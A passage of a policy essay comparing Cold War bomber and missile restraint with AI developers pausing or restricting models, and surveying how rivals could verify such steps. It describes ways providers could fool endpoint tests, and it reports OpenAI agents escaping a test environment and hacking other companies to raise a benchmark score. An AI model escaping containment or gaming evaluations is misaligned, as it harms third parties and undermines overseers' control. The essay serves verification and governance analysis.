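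The dates of the border crisis fit this explanation poorly. The Soviet and Chinese premiers had met at Beijing's airport on September 11. China announced on October 7 that it would hold talks on the border, and the talks opened on October 20, a week before the B-52s flew toward the Soviet Union. Chinese leaders still feared a surprise attack and dispersed their forces in mid-October, so an American warning could have had some effect. But American records point to Vietnam as the reason for the alert, and Chinese officials could say only what they had heard or believed about a decision made in Moscow. To show that the bombers stopped a Soviet attack, a historian would need Soviet evidence that leaders had been about to order one and changed their minds because of the alert.

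Half a century later, people who have read the American documents still disagree about which country the signal concerned, and Soviet officers had to interpret it within two weeks and without those documents. The end of the alert was just as hard to interpret, because Nixon never publicly admitted that it had begun. If Moscow did notice the B-52s going home, it could not tell whether Nixon had changed his mind, finished an exercise or given up.

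### The stand-down of 1991

The best case for bombers as a means of reassurance comes from a stand-down rather than a recall. In a televised speech on September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush ordered all American strategic bombers to stand down from alert immediately. Strategic Air Command had kept some of them loaded and ready to take off since 1957. Bush asked the Soviet Union to make a comparable gesture by keeping its mobile missiles in their garrisons.

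The bomber stand-down was one part of a much larger package. Bush also announced that the United States would destroy its land-based short-range nuclear weapons, remove those on ships, and take off alert the long-range missiles it was due to give up under START.

Mikhail Gorbachev answered eight days later. He took Soviet heavy bombers and 503 long-range missiles off alert, put the bombers' weapons into storage, and kept rail-mobile missiles at their bases. He matched most of Bush's cuts to short-range weapons. He also went beyond what Bush had asked for by halting nuclear tests for a year and promising to cut Soviet strategic warheads to 5,000, below the START limit.

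Bush's approach was very close to what Osgood had proposed thirty years earlier. Bush announced his steps publicly, began them without waiting for a reply, and invited a response without making the stand-down depend on it. He had also telephoned Gorbachev before the speech, so Moscow was not surprised. Each leader could see what the other had offered and respond in kind. Because the changes did not need a treaty, they could begin within days, whereas START had taken nine years to negotiate.

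The bomber stand-down was among the parts of the exchange that a rival could most easily check for itself. A bomber on ground alert stood fueled and armed near the end of a runway, with its crew living close by, so satellites could show when it was gone. Promises about short-range weapons were harder to check. The two leaders had not agreed on any inspections, and American officials later complained that they could not tell whether Russia had carried out all its promises.

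The American stand-down was also one of those that gave up the least security. Americans no longer expected a surprise attack, and most of the warheads that could reach the Soviet Union quickly were on missiles and submarines, many of which stayed ready to fire. Gorbachev's matching step may have given up even less, since Western analysts generally believed that the Soviet Union did not keep its bombers on daily alert. If the two governments had been on worse terms, they could have dismissed each other's gestures as empty.

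The American and Soviet governments had reasons besides the bomber stand-down to believe each other. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's military alliance, had dissolved in the summer of 1991, and Gorbachev had wanted deep nuclear cuts for years. In August, hard-liners tried to overthrow him and failed, but the attempt left Bush worried about who would control thousands of Soviet nuclear weapons if the country broke apart. He wanted Gorbachev to be able to bring the weapons back to safe storage, and an American offer made that easier to justify in Moscow. The bomber stand-down was part of how the two governments dealt with this shared problem.

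The stand-down therefore deserves little credit for ending the hostility. But it shows that a visible, reversible step can draw a matching one from a rival that already wants to cooperate, and that such steps can last. Bush made further cuts in January 1992, and Boris Yeltsin, by then Russia's leader, responded within a day. American bombers could have gone back on alert within days at any time, but they stayed off it for decades.

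### Bomber flights since 2012

The modern argument is about bomber flights that are meant to be seen. Since 2012 the United States has flown what it calls bomber assurance and deterrence missions. "Assurance" here means convincing an ally that the United States will defend it, not reassuring a rival.

Some of these flights looked more like threats than restraint. Klare (2022) reports in *The B-52 Bomber* that in September 2020 two B-52s made a mock attack on Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic Sea, while another made a similar run near Crimea. Klare includes recall among the reasons the Air Force kept the B-52, but he thinks that since Vietnam the fear it creates has been as valuable as the bombs it carries. In February 2022, four B-52s flew to Britain as Russian troops gathered around Ukraine, and Russia invaded two weeks later. The bombers may still have helped protect NATO countries,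 which Russia did not attack, but they evidently did not calm the crisis.

North Korea has been the main test case. Doyle notes that after American bombers flew over South Korea in March 2013, North Korea announced the restart of a reactor that produces plutonium, and a year later it fired two medium-range missiles. After North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in January 2016, the United States sent a B-52, and North Korea launched a long-range rocket soon afterward. Doyle believes the flights raised tensions and helped the regime justify its weapons by confirming that it faced a nuclear threat.

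Lowther answers that the United States never threatened to attack North Korea for testing weapons, so the tests do not show that any threat failed. In his view, the flights are meant to deter an attack on South Korea and to convince South Koreans that they don't need their own nuclear weapons, which 66 percent of them wanted in a 2013 survey. He also insists that tensions would have been higher without the flights. That may be true, but he offers no evidence, and nobody can rerun those years without the bombers. Doyle gets the order of events wrong when he writes that Russia annexed Crimea in the weeks and months after American bombers visited Britain in June 2014. The annexation had taken place in March.

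The two men disagree less about reassuring rivals than their tone suggests. Doyle concedes that the flights may do more for allies than against enemies. Lowther cites a 2013 study by the RAND Corporation, a research organization with close ties to the Air Force. He says it examined dozens of crises and found that bombers were the most stabilizing way to send political signals. But bombers could well be more stabilizing than missiles without making a rival feel safe.

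A bomber flight can also carry a meaning its sender did not intend. In 2017 the United States sent B-1B bombers to South Korea several times. The Cato Institute notes that the Air Force had finished removing their ability to carry nuclear weapons by March 2011, so Washington probably saw the flights as a show of conventional strength. North Korea's state news agency called them "nuclear bomb dropping drills". This may have been propaganda, but North Korean officers may also have believed it. New START had allowed Russia to check the conversion, but North Korea had no such right, and from the ground a converted bomber looks much like one that still carries nuclear weapons. The United States had given up a dangerous capability, but North Korea either did not know this or disregarded it.

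The Air Force has tried to find out what its flights achieve. Its commanders asked a group of officers at Air University to study the question, and Robinson and Mauroni (2017), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Assurance and Deterrence Missions*, collected the results. The group found that neither the Air Force nor the command in charge of the missions had publicly stated what effect they should have. Many details were secret, and the part of the Air Force that supplied the bombers was mainly concerned with whether each flight had gone according to plan. The officers had to devise their own measures:

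- Major Erick Saks compared nine missions, three each aimed at Russia, China and North Korea. State media in those countries covered a mission more when the Air Force publicized it more and when the government there seemed to find it more threatening.
- Colonel Eric Paulson surveyed students at the Baltic Defense College and found that flights which physically came to the region were the ones that assured allies.
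- Major Kenneth Howell found that South Korean officers and the public viewed the flights favorably, although this support might be weakening as North Korea became more aggressive.
- Major Jonathan King found that hostile language about the United States and South Korea increased in North Korean state media after the flights.

King suggested that the angrier language might mean deterrence was working, or at least that the flights affected Kim Jong Un's government. Either is possible, since a government that feels threatened may complain loudly and still behave more carefully. But calmer language could also have counted as success, so King's measure cannot settle whether the flights deter. It is more useful for judging reassurance, because a rival that has just received evidence of peaceful intentions should not become more hostile, at least in public, but North Korea did.

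These were short studies by serving officers, and they measured words and opinions, not military decisions. None examined what happened when the bombers left. The Air Force publicizes the arrival of bombers because the arrival is meant to impress people, so even the most systematic research on bomber signaling offers little evidence on whether recalling them helps.

### Time, threats and reassurance

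The claim that bombers give their owner time has the most support. Gromyko's complaint is evidence for it, because he described American commanders who had launched bombers on false alarms and recalled them without starting a war. A president relying on missiles would have had to choose between firing them and waiting.

Bombers can also convey a threat, but there is much less agreement on how often the threat works. Khrushchev clearly noticed the 1962 patrols. Soviet leaders may not have connected the 1969 flights with Vietnam, and North Korea kept building weapons.

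These cases offer no good evidence that recalling bombers reassured the country they had been flying toward. The one success, in 1991, was a stand-down that removed a decades-old threat, whereas a recall only ends a threat the sender has recently made. An AI developer that wants to follow the 1991 example should restrict something its rival already feared before the dispute began, and it will need a rival willing to respond.

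## What outsiders can see of a restricted or paused model

In 1991 satellites could show that bombers had left the end of a runway, but they can't show what a developer has done with a model. Outsiders can test a public model themselves, which makes it the easiest thing to check, but it is often what a rival fears least. To learn about internal versions or a training pause, they need leaks, spies or the developer's cooperation.

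### Testing the public service

Programs usually reach a model through an application programming interface (API), a service that receives text and returns the model's answer. Each address where a company offers a particular model is called an endpoint. Anyone with an account can see when an endpoint closes, as Willison did in June, or request a blocked task and see whether the model refuses.

It is harder to tell whether a working endpoint still serves the same model. A developer that promised to offer only a weakened version could quietly bring back the stronger one. Researchers have mostly studied the case where a company charges for an expensive model and serves a cheaper one, but similar tests apply here.

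Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used a statistical test to check whether an endpoint serves the model it is supposed to. The tester sends the same prompts to the endpoint and to a trusted copy of the model, and measures how much the two sets of answers differ. The tester then repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two sets, measuring the difference each time. If the original difference is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. With about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77% chance of catching the alterations they tried. In summer 2024 they applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for Llama, a family of models that Meta lets anyone download. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's own release.

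Unofficial resellers may be worse. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined 24 endpoints advertised as providing access to well-known models, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity.

A provider that expects such a test can often defeat it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that software trained to recognize a model by its writing did no better than chance when the provider had merely compressed the model to save money. The equality test failed when only a fifth of the answers came from a compressed version. A provider can also recognize likely test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method could reliably catch a determined provider.

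Later methods are more sensitive. One difficulty is that honest providers run the same model with different settings, which change its answers. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, deals with this in three steps:

1. It scores how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it.
2. It adjusts for any shift that affects all the answers together, since a provider's settings tend to do that.
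3. It counts the answers that are still far outside the normal range, and raises an alarm if there are more than honest settings would produce.

The test uses 200 requests and costs less than 16 cents in API charges. When a substitute model answered one request in ten, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 trials with different models and settings. But in one trial, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform, the test detected it only 7% of the time, even when it answered a quarter of the requests. A developer that secretly changed a restricted model would probably also use a closely related model.

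*API-TAIL* also needs the advertised model's weights, which outsiders do not have for closed models such as Fable 5. For these models, a tester can only compare an endpoint's current behavior with its past behavior.

Outsiders can sometimes detect changes to a model very cheaply. A language model gives every possible next word or word fragment a probability, and some APIs reveal the highest ones. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent endpoints the single letter "x" every hour and watched for lasting shifts in these probabilities. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of additional training. A year of hourly checks would cost about 14 cents at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes across 189 endpoints. They also asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two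 did not reply and the other two would not give details.

Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, returned probabilities. A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), therefore uses only the model's text. It looks for short prompts for which two possible first words are almost equally likely. With its randomness set to the minimum, the model sometimes gives one word and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that one of the words stops appearing. In 23 days the researchers found lasting changes on eight of 53 endpoints. One change matched a public notice from the provider, Together AI, that it had redirected requests to a different model.

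At GPT-4.1's prices, a government could use either method to check a restricted model every hour for less than three dollars a year. But neither method can distinguish a change caused by retraining from one caused by new chips or a software fault. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's systems made some of Claude's answers worse and went undetected for weeks, though at their peak they affected 16% of requests to one model. A suspicious government that noticed such a change during a dispute could mistake it for a broken promise.

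The methods would also miss one of the easiest ways to lift a restriction. Anthropic blocks cyberattack requests with classifiers that are separate from the model. If Anthropic switched them off, the model would probably still answer "x" as before. A tester has to send requests that should be blocked to find out whether the block is still in place.

### What 300 refusals show

In the earlier 60-day example, a developer blocked its model from writing code that exploits software flaws. Suppose the foreign government's testers send 300 independent requests for such code, and the model refuses them all.

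If the model complied with a share *p* of such requests, the chance of 300 refusals in a row would be (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. For *p* = 1%, that is about 5%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model complies with less than about 1% of such requests. This is an example of the rule of three, which says that after *n* independent attempts with no successes, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3/*n*.

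A rate just under 1% could still be dangerous, because someone who sent 10,000 requests might get nearly 100 useful answers. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, the testers would need about 30,000 refusals with no successes.

The result also applies only to the kind of prompts the testers used. If they reworded one request 300 times, the same filter rule might have stopped every version, and they would have learned little more than they would from one attempt. Criminals also don't choose prompts at random, and will keep using any wording that works. Even thousands of hours of testing on Fable 5 had not settled the matter for the American government in June.

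A developer could also keep the block for the public and quietly lift it for certain customers. If it did so for one account in 100, testers would need about 300 randomly chosen accounts to have a 95% chance of including one that could get the code. A government can open accounts under other names, but it cannot draw a random sample from the developer's business customers.

The developer could help by letting the testers test through its customers' accounts, or by publishing a list of exemptions, though the testers would have to trust the list. They would also have to keep testing, because 300 refusals on Monday do not show that the block was still in place on Tuesday.

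### Behind the endpoint

A test of a public endpoint shows nothing about versions that run elsewhere. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but a thousand refusals from Fable 5 would not show what Anthropic's trusted partners could get from Mythos 5, what Anthropic's own employees could do, or what the Pentagon was doing with copies of Claude that even Anthropic could not see. Patell and Guest note that the Pentagon had also made awards of up to $200 million each to Google, OpenAI and xAI, so a foreign government would have to wonder about four companies' models.

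A training pause is even less visible from outside. The public model stays the same whether or not its successor is still in training, and a developer may wait months before releasing a model it has trained.

Outsiders sometimes learn about internal models because something goes wrong. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause its training. Although the agents had done harm outside the company, outsiders still needed OpenAI to explain why the agents had acted as they did and how it had responded.

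A rival can also look for leaks. Developing a leading model takes many people, and any of them might reveal that a pause is false. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) counted 287 contributors named by OpenAI for GPT-4, 529 by Meta for Llama 3 and 1,254 by Google for Gemini. The lists probably leave out many others, such as the people who maintain the data centers.

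*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests paying whistleblowers and offering them and their families asylum. It cites the American financial regulator, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Intelligence agencies could also intercept messages, recruit employees, and watch for unusual hiring or chip rentals.

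A rival with good sources could learn things that no API test would show, such as whether a training run had resumed, which version the staff were using, or what the developer had promised its own government. A single dated internal message could expose a false pause, but no leak could confirm a real one as conclusively. If a rival hears nothing, the developer may be keeping its word, or it may have given the secret work to a few people it trusts. Silence will also be weaker evidence of a pause as AI systems take over more of the research, since fewer employees will know what is going on.

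Espionage can also make the dispute worse. A spy who breaks into a developer's network to check on a pause may be able to copy the model, and the developer would have little reason to believe the spy only wanted to look. A government that finds proof of cheating this way may have to keep it secret to protect its source, while the developer continues to deny the cheating.

### Watching data centers from outside

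The largest AI data centers are hard to hide. Satellites can photograph the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and infrared cameras can detect the heat. Baker and colleagues still treat satellite images only as a supplement to other methods, because a government could put a data center underground or underwater, or disguise it as another kind of building. A developer could also spread its training over many smaller sites.

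Even at a known data center, heat shows only that the chips are working. A developer that pauses a training run can use the same chips to answer customers or train another model, so the site may stay just as hot. Satellite images could show that a bomber, which was itself the threat, had left the runway, but a data center looks the same whatever model it is running.

A developer could make a pause visible by shutting down a whole site and letting it go cold. This signal would be expensive, since a large data center earns nothing while it is off. It would also be crude, because harmless work there would have to stop too, and the rival would still be unsure about the developer's other sites.

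Power readings from inside a data center may show more. During a large training run, thousands of chips often work in step for weeks, while customer demand rises and falls during the day. Baker and colleagues think such readings may help distinguish AI development from deployment but are too coarse to show whether the rules allow a particular training run.

Power meters may also be less useful for detecting reinforcement learning, the stage that OpenAI paused, because generating attempts to be scored uses the chips in much the same way as answering customers does. It would probably have been hard to tell from a power meter whether that pause was real.

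Research is even harder to detect. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, took less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. He knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually have to test them on more chips, and those tests are easier to notice. A rival therefore has a better chance of checking a pause on large training runs than a pause on research.

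### Letting inspectors in

With the developer's cooperation, outsiders could check much more. Baker and colleagues consider how governments might verify an agreement about large-scale AI, which they take to mean thousands of chips running for several months. Their inspectors would start from the developer's own confidential report of what its chips had done, and would have to answer four questions:

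- Did the chips really do the work in the report?
- Did that work follow the rules?
- Did the developer use its known data centers for anything it left out?
- Does it have any hidden data centers?

A cheat needs to escape only one of these checks, so the system is about as strong as its weakest part. Baker and colleagues therefore want several independent methods that could back each other up.

| Method | How it would work | Main difficulty |
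|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations confidentially | Somebody has to come forward |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and compare their answers | Employees may lie well |
| National intelligence | Governments use their spies and intercepts | Other countries cannot easily confirm the findings |
| Sensors | Meters compare the chips' power use with the reported work | The measurements are imprecise |
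| Network taps | Devices sample the data that passes between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Security features in chips | Chips sign a record of what they ran | Today's chips are probably too easy to hack |

Governments could use the first three fairly soon, because they depend on people and have precedents in other fields. The last three need much more research. Baker and colleagues found that, as of early 2025, hardly anyone was working on most of the specific technical problems. They mention $4.1 million in 2024 grants for one family of devices, and $2 million to $10 million more that a funder expected to give in 2025. By comparison, they estimate that replacing four million H100 chips with more secure ones could cost $120 billion.

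#### Accounting for computing time

Suppose a developer reports that it used a cluster of 10,000 chips only to answer customers' queries during a 14-day training pause. Over that period, the cluster could have provided up to 3.36 million chip-hours of computing (a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour).

The inspectors could rerun a random sample of the reported work on chips they trust and check whether the results roughly match. They would then estimate how many chip-hours all the reported work needed and compare this with the power readings. If the chips had used much more electricity than the work required, the developer would have to explain the difference.

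But if the comparison were accurate only to within 5% of the cluster's capacity, it could miss 168,000 chip-hours. In this illustrative case, the developer could secretly run 500 chips for the whole pause. That would not be enough to train a leading model, but it would be enough to run many of the small experiments that Scher describes.

Baker and colleagues point out that narrower claims are easier to check. A developer could show what one cluster had done without having to prove that there were no hidden data centers. In a dispute over one training run, this might satisfy a rival that was confident the developer had no other cluster large enough for the run. The developer could still copy the half-trained model to another company's data center, so inspectors would also have to monitor data leaving the cluster.

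#### Records from the chips

The most direct evidence would come from the chips. With attestation, a chip produces a signed record of the program and model it is running. An outsider can check this record against the model the developer has promised to serve. Nvidia already sells chips with a form of this technology. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one of them and found that the protection reduced total output by less than 3% when the chip handled 64 requests at once. Britain's AI Security Institute has also used such features to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic.

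The technology works today, and the slowdown seems tolerable, but the outsider has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the developer. That may be acceptable to an ordinary customer, but China is unlikely to rely on an American company's chips to verify that another American company had kept a promise. The protection is also too weak to stop a government determined to cheat. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security chip using a laptop. And a signed record shows only what one chip ran, so the outsider still can't see what the developer's other chips were doing.

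Chips that enforce a pause themselves would be a further step. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", which could include limits on how much computing a cluster can do and chips that need a license to run. The paper acknowledges that the hardware is not ready. A pause button could also frighten the countries it was supposed to reassure, because whoever controlled the licenses might be able to shut down another country's data centers.

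#### Auditors on site

Human inspection could start sooner. Scher catalogs 28 ways to verify an international ban on certain AI research, and several could also help verify a pause. Auditors could work full-time at the developer, much as American regulators have kept resident inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Several employees from different divisions could regularly sign statements that no forbidden research was under way. Auditors could also test new models for improvements that the permitted work did not explain.

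An agreed right to inspect may go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member country demand an inspection of any site in another member country at short notice, and the other country may not refuse. No country has ever made such a demand.

For the 60-day block, the developer and the foreign government could probably agree on outside testers within weeks, because the testers need little more than accounts and a list of exemptions. Arranging an audit of a training pause would take longer, because the auditors would need to see internal systems, and the two sides would first have to choose the auditors and decide what they could look at and what they could report.

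### Openness and secrecy

A developer may be especially reluctant to give access to the people who most need convincing. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem has prevented most arms agreements. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a country is keeping its word, but not so much that it endangers the country. They find evidence of this trade-off in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. The Soviet Union's refusal to allow Arctic inspection in 1958 fits their argument.

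An inspector checking an AI developer's promise could also see a lot that is unrelated to it. To confirm that a training run has stopped, the inspector may need to see code, experiment records and how the data center works. A competitor could use this information to catch up, and a hostile government could use it to plan a cyberattack. An inspector who learns exactly how a classifier blocks dangerous requests may also learn how to get around it.

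Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that a rival could exploit joint work on AI safety to gain sensitive information or plant hidden weaknesses in shared systems. They still consider verification research one of the more suitable subjects for cooperation. In one of their historical examples, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs in the early 1960s for locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. These locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

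Baker and colleagues would reduce the conflict by limiting what information leaves the building. The two sides could set up a small group of computers to analyze the developer's data. The inspectors would control the machines, while the developer controlled everything that went in or out. The inspectors might receive only a "pass" or "fail". Limiting what gets out is harder with human auditors, who remember what they have seen. Baker and colleagues cite Harack and colleagues (2025) for possible measures, which go as far as physically isolating auditors who volunteer for the job. AI auditors could have their memories erased afterward, but it was not clear when they would be reliable enough.

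The conflict is much milder for a restriction on a public model than for a training pause. Testers who try to get around a block see roughly what a customer sees. They may find a bypass, but the developer would want to know about it. To check a pause, outsiders need access to some of the developer's most valuable secrets.

### The first steps toward outside checks

On July 28, 2026, employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes their view that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress across the industry. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI,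 and Meta*, reported that the signers included senior executives. The signers also included people who build the most advanced models, so their view is good evidence that an adequate system for checking a joint pause did not yet exist.

IFP, a Washington think tank, later put the number of signers at over 1,300. It recommended that the United States use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes work together on the technology. According to Fudan University, Anthropic's research institute also intended to bring together officials, scientists, civil society groups and competitors to discuss how a pause might work.

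A more definite commitment came from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary promises that companies signed with President Trump on September 29. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may have to choose their auditors before the standards are settled.

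These auditors could show the American government and public more of what the companies do internally. They would probably do less to reassure a foreign government, which has no reason to trust an auditor that an American company hires under an agreement with the American president. That government might trust the auditor more if it could help choose one, or if the auditor came from a country both sides trusted.

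A review of Anthropic shows how much access matters, even to a reviewer with no connection to a rival state. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a group that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from acting against their developers' intentions. The claim was about the risk in July 2026, and METR published its review in October.

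METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic deserves some credit for showing METR material that made the company look worse. But METR needed that material to reach its conclusion, and it could not take account of anything Anthropic had not shown it. A foreign government with only the public version would have had less evidence than METR and a higher opinion of Anthropic's monitoring.

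## How quickly restraint can be undone

If outsiders confirm that a restriction is in place, how much this reassures a rival depends on how soon the developer could lift it and what could happen before the rival found out.

The comparison with bombers is misleading here because recalling a bomber withdraws a threat, while lifting a restriction withdraws a reassurance, as reversing one of Osgood's initiatives would. A rival therefore wants bombers to be quick to recall but restrictions to be slow to lift. Because the developer can change its mind within minutes, it can take a first step more easily, but that step reassures the rival less.

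Recallable bombers and temporary AI restrictions also differ in what happens when no one acts. Under positive control, a bomber crew that heard nothing flew home, whereas a developer's 60-day block ends unless the developer extends it.

A bomber stand-down is a closer match, since it is also a form of restraint that a government can reverse. But a government that wants its bombers back on alert has to bring weapons out of storage, load and fuel the aircraft, and move crews close to the runway. This takes many hours or days, and satellites can detect much of it. When the United States stood its bombers down in 1991, Soviet leaders could expect some notice if the United States reversed the decision.

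### Working out the warning margin

The warning margin is the time a sender needs to restore the threat, plus the time it would then take to do harm, minus the time the rival needs to notice. The restraint protects the rival only if this margin is longer than the time the rival needs to respond.

In the table, the flight times are the ones given earlier for bombers and missiles, and the other figures are illustrative.

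| Restraint | Time to restore the threat | Time from then to harm | Time to notice | Warning margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers off alert | 48 hours | 9 hours | 12 hours | 45 hours |
| Missile with no target set | Seconds | 30 minutes | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Block on a public model, lifted for everyone | Minutes | 48 hours | 2 hours | About 46 hours |
| The same block, lifted for one customer | Minutes | 48 hours | 7 days | Minus 5 days |
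| Training pause, ended in secret | 1 day | 90 days | 60 days | 31 days |

The developer can lift the public block in minutes, but the block still has about the same margin as the bombers, because somebody would then have to use the model to find a flaw and break into a hospital. Hourly tests would reveal the change long before that. But while 45 hours is enough for an air force to disperse its own bombers, a health ministry might need weeks to get every hospital to fix its software.

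When the developer lifts the block for only one customer, the harm comes five days before the rival notices, so the margin is negative. The training pause has the longest margin because the developer still has to finish the model before anyone can use it. If the developer paused a few days before the end of the run, much of that margin would disappear.

A government that detects a missile launch knows it is under attack, but restoring a blocked AI function is not an attack. The developer may only want its customers back, as Anthropic presumably did when Fable 5 returned after 19 days. A rival that treated every restored function as hostile would raise many false alarms, so it has to judge how much harm someone could do with the function before anybody noticed.

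Suppose criminals can complete one break-in every two days once the function is back. If the rival notices within hours and the developer restores the block the same day, there may be no break-ins, but if nobody notices for a week, there may be three. Any attack program the criminals wrote that week would also still work after the block was restored.

Even a developer can take a long time to notice trouble in its own systems. OpenAI's researchers took about a week to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026, according to 杨 in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, an article from a Chinese financial news site. By September the company was much faster. In *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*, 吴 (2026) reported for Chinese state television that an agent got around the network limits of its test environment on September 20 and OpenAI's monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes. Human reviewers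 stepped in three minutes later and ended the training run after two and a half hours. But a foreign government would not have received that alert, and would have learned of the incident five days later, when OpenAI published it.

### Missiles without targets

The closest nuclear parallel to a software switch is an agreement about where missiles are aimed. In Moscow on January 14, 1994, Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin promised that by May 30 their strategic missiles would no longer be aimed at any target in day-to-day operation. American crews removed the target data from some missiles. The older Minuteman III could not be left without a target, so crews aimed it at the open ocean.

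A year later, Clinton told Congress that "not a single Russian missile is pointed at the children of America", but he had no way to check this. The agreement included no inspections, and a satellite photograph of a silo does not show what is stored in the missile's guidance computer.

The detargeting agreement was also very easy to reverse. Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel (1997) wrote in *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* that commanders could reload the targets within seconds. They welcomed the agreement as a gesture but thought it had little military significance. They wrote that it did not even protect Americans from an accidental Russian launch, because a Russian missile fired without a target would automatically revert to its wartime target. Blair knew the American procedures firsthand as a former Minuteman launch officer, but he had to rely on other people's accounts of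 the Russian ones.

The agreement had some value, since an American missile launched by accident would probably have fallen into the sea. The two presidents also told their own armed forces and publics that they no longer treated each other as enemies, and China and the United States made a similar promise in 1998. But these promises followed better relations and did little to create them. In 2008, President Vladimir Putin warned that Russia might aim missiles at Ukraine if it joined NATO and hosted American missile defenses, a possibility other countries learned of because he chose to announce it.

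A classifier that blocks dangerous requests is like the missile's target setting, because the developer can switch it off in moments and the data center will look the same from outside. Outsiders can test whether a public model blocks these requests, but for the version that the developer's own staff use, a rival has to take the developer's word, as Clinton had to take Yeltsin's about where Russia's missiles were aimed.

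When President Bush took the Minuteman II missiles off alert in 1991, technicians went to the silos and locked a safety switch on each missile. To reverse this, they would have had to visit every silo again. Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel wanted more steps like this, to add hours, days or weeks to the time needed for a launch.

### The test moratorium of 1958–61

The agreement on targets was never seriously tested. An earlier pause was, and it ended badly.

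In August 1958, President Eisenhower offered to stop nuclear tests for a year from October 31, when talks on a test ban were due to begin. The Soviet Union stopped testing in early November, and for almost three years the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested no nuclear weapons, though no treaty required this. When Eisenhower's commitment ran out at the end of 1959, he said that the United States was free to test again but would announce it first. Khrushchev promised not to resume unless the Western powers did.

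On August 30, 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later. It carried out more than 50 tests in just over two months. One of them, at around 50 megatons, was the largest explosion anyone has ever set off.

Moscow hid its preparations, but it announced the tests, which were easy to detect, with only two days' notice. The physicist Andrei Sakharov recalled that Khrushchev told the weapons scientists of his decision to test at a meeting in July, and Sakharov sent Khrushchev a note objecting. The United States held an underground test on September 15 but was not ready to test in the atmosphere until April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet announcement.

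The Soviet Union gained a lead in weapons research because it had prepared to resume testing and the United States had not. In March 1962, Kennedy said that Americans had learned enough "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". He also rejected pausing while staying ready to resume, arguing that good scientists would not keep preparing for an experiment that might never take place.

Fifteen months later, Kennedy announced the halt in atmospheric testing that Osgood's supporters admire. It too had no inspectors, but atmospheric tests were easy to detect, and the United States had just completed a large series of its own tests, so he had less to fear from a sudden Soviet return to testing.

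An AI developer could prepare for the end of a training pause in much the same way, by improving its code and data and testing ideas on a few chips. If its competitor stopped all work, the developer would have a lead as soon as the pause ended, even if both had kept their promises. A pause on large training runs alone therefore favors whichever developer does more with the small runs still allowed.

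### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped and restarted parts of its training twice in 2026. The pauses show how quickly a leading developer can stop and restart, and how soon outsiders hear about it. They don't test whether a pause can reassure a rival, because OpenAI was responding to safety problems rather than trying to send a signal.

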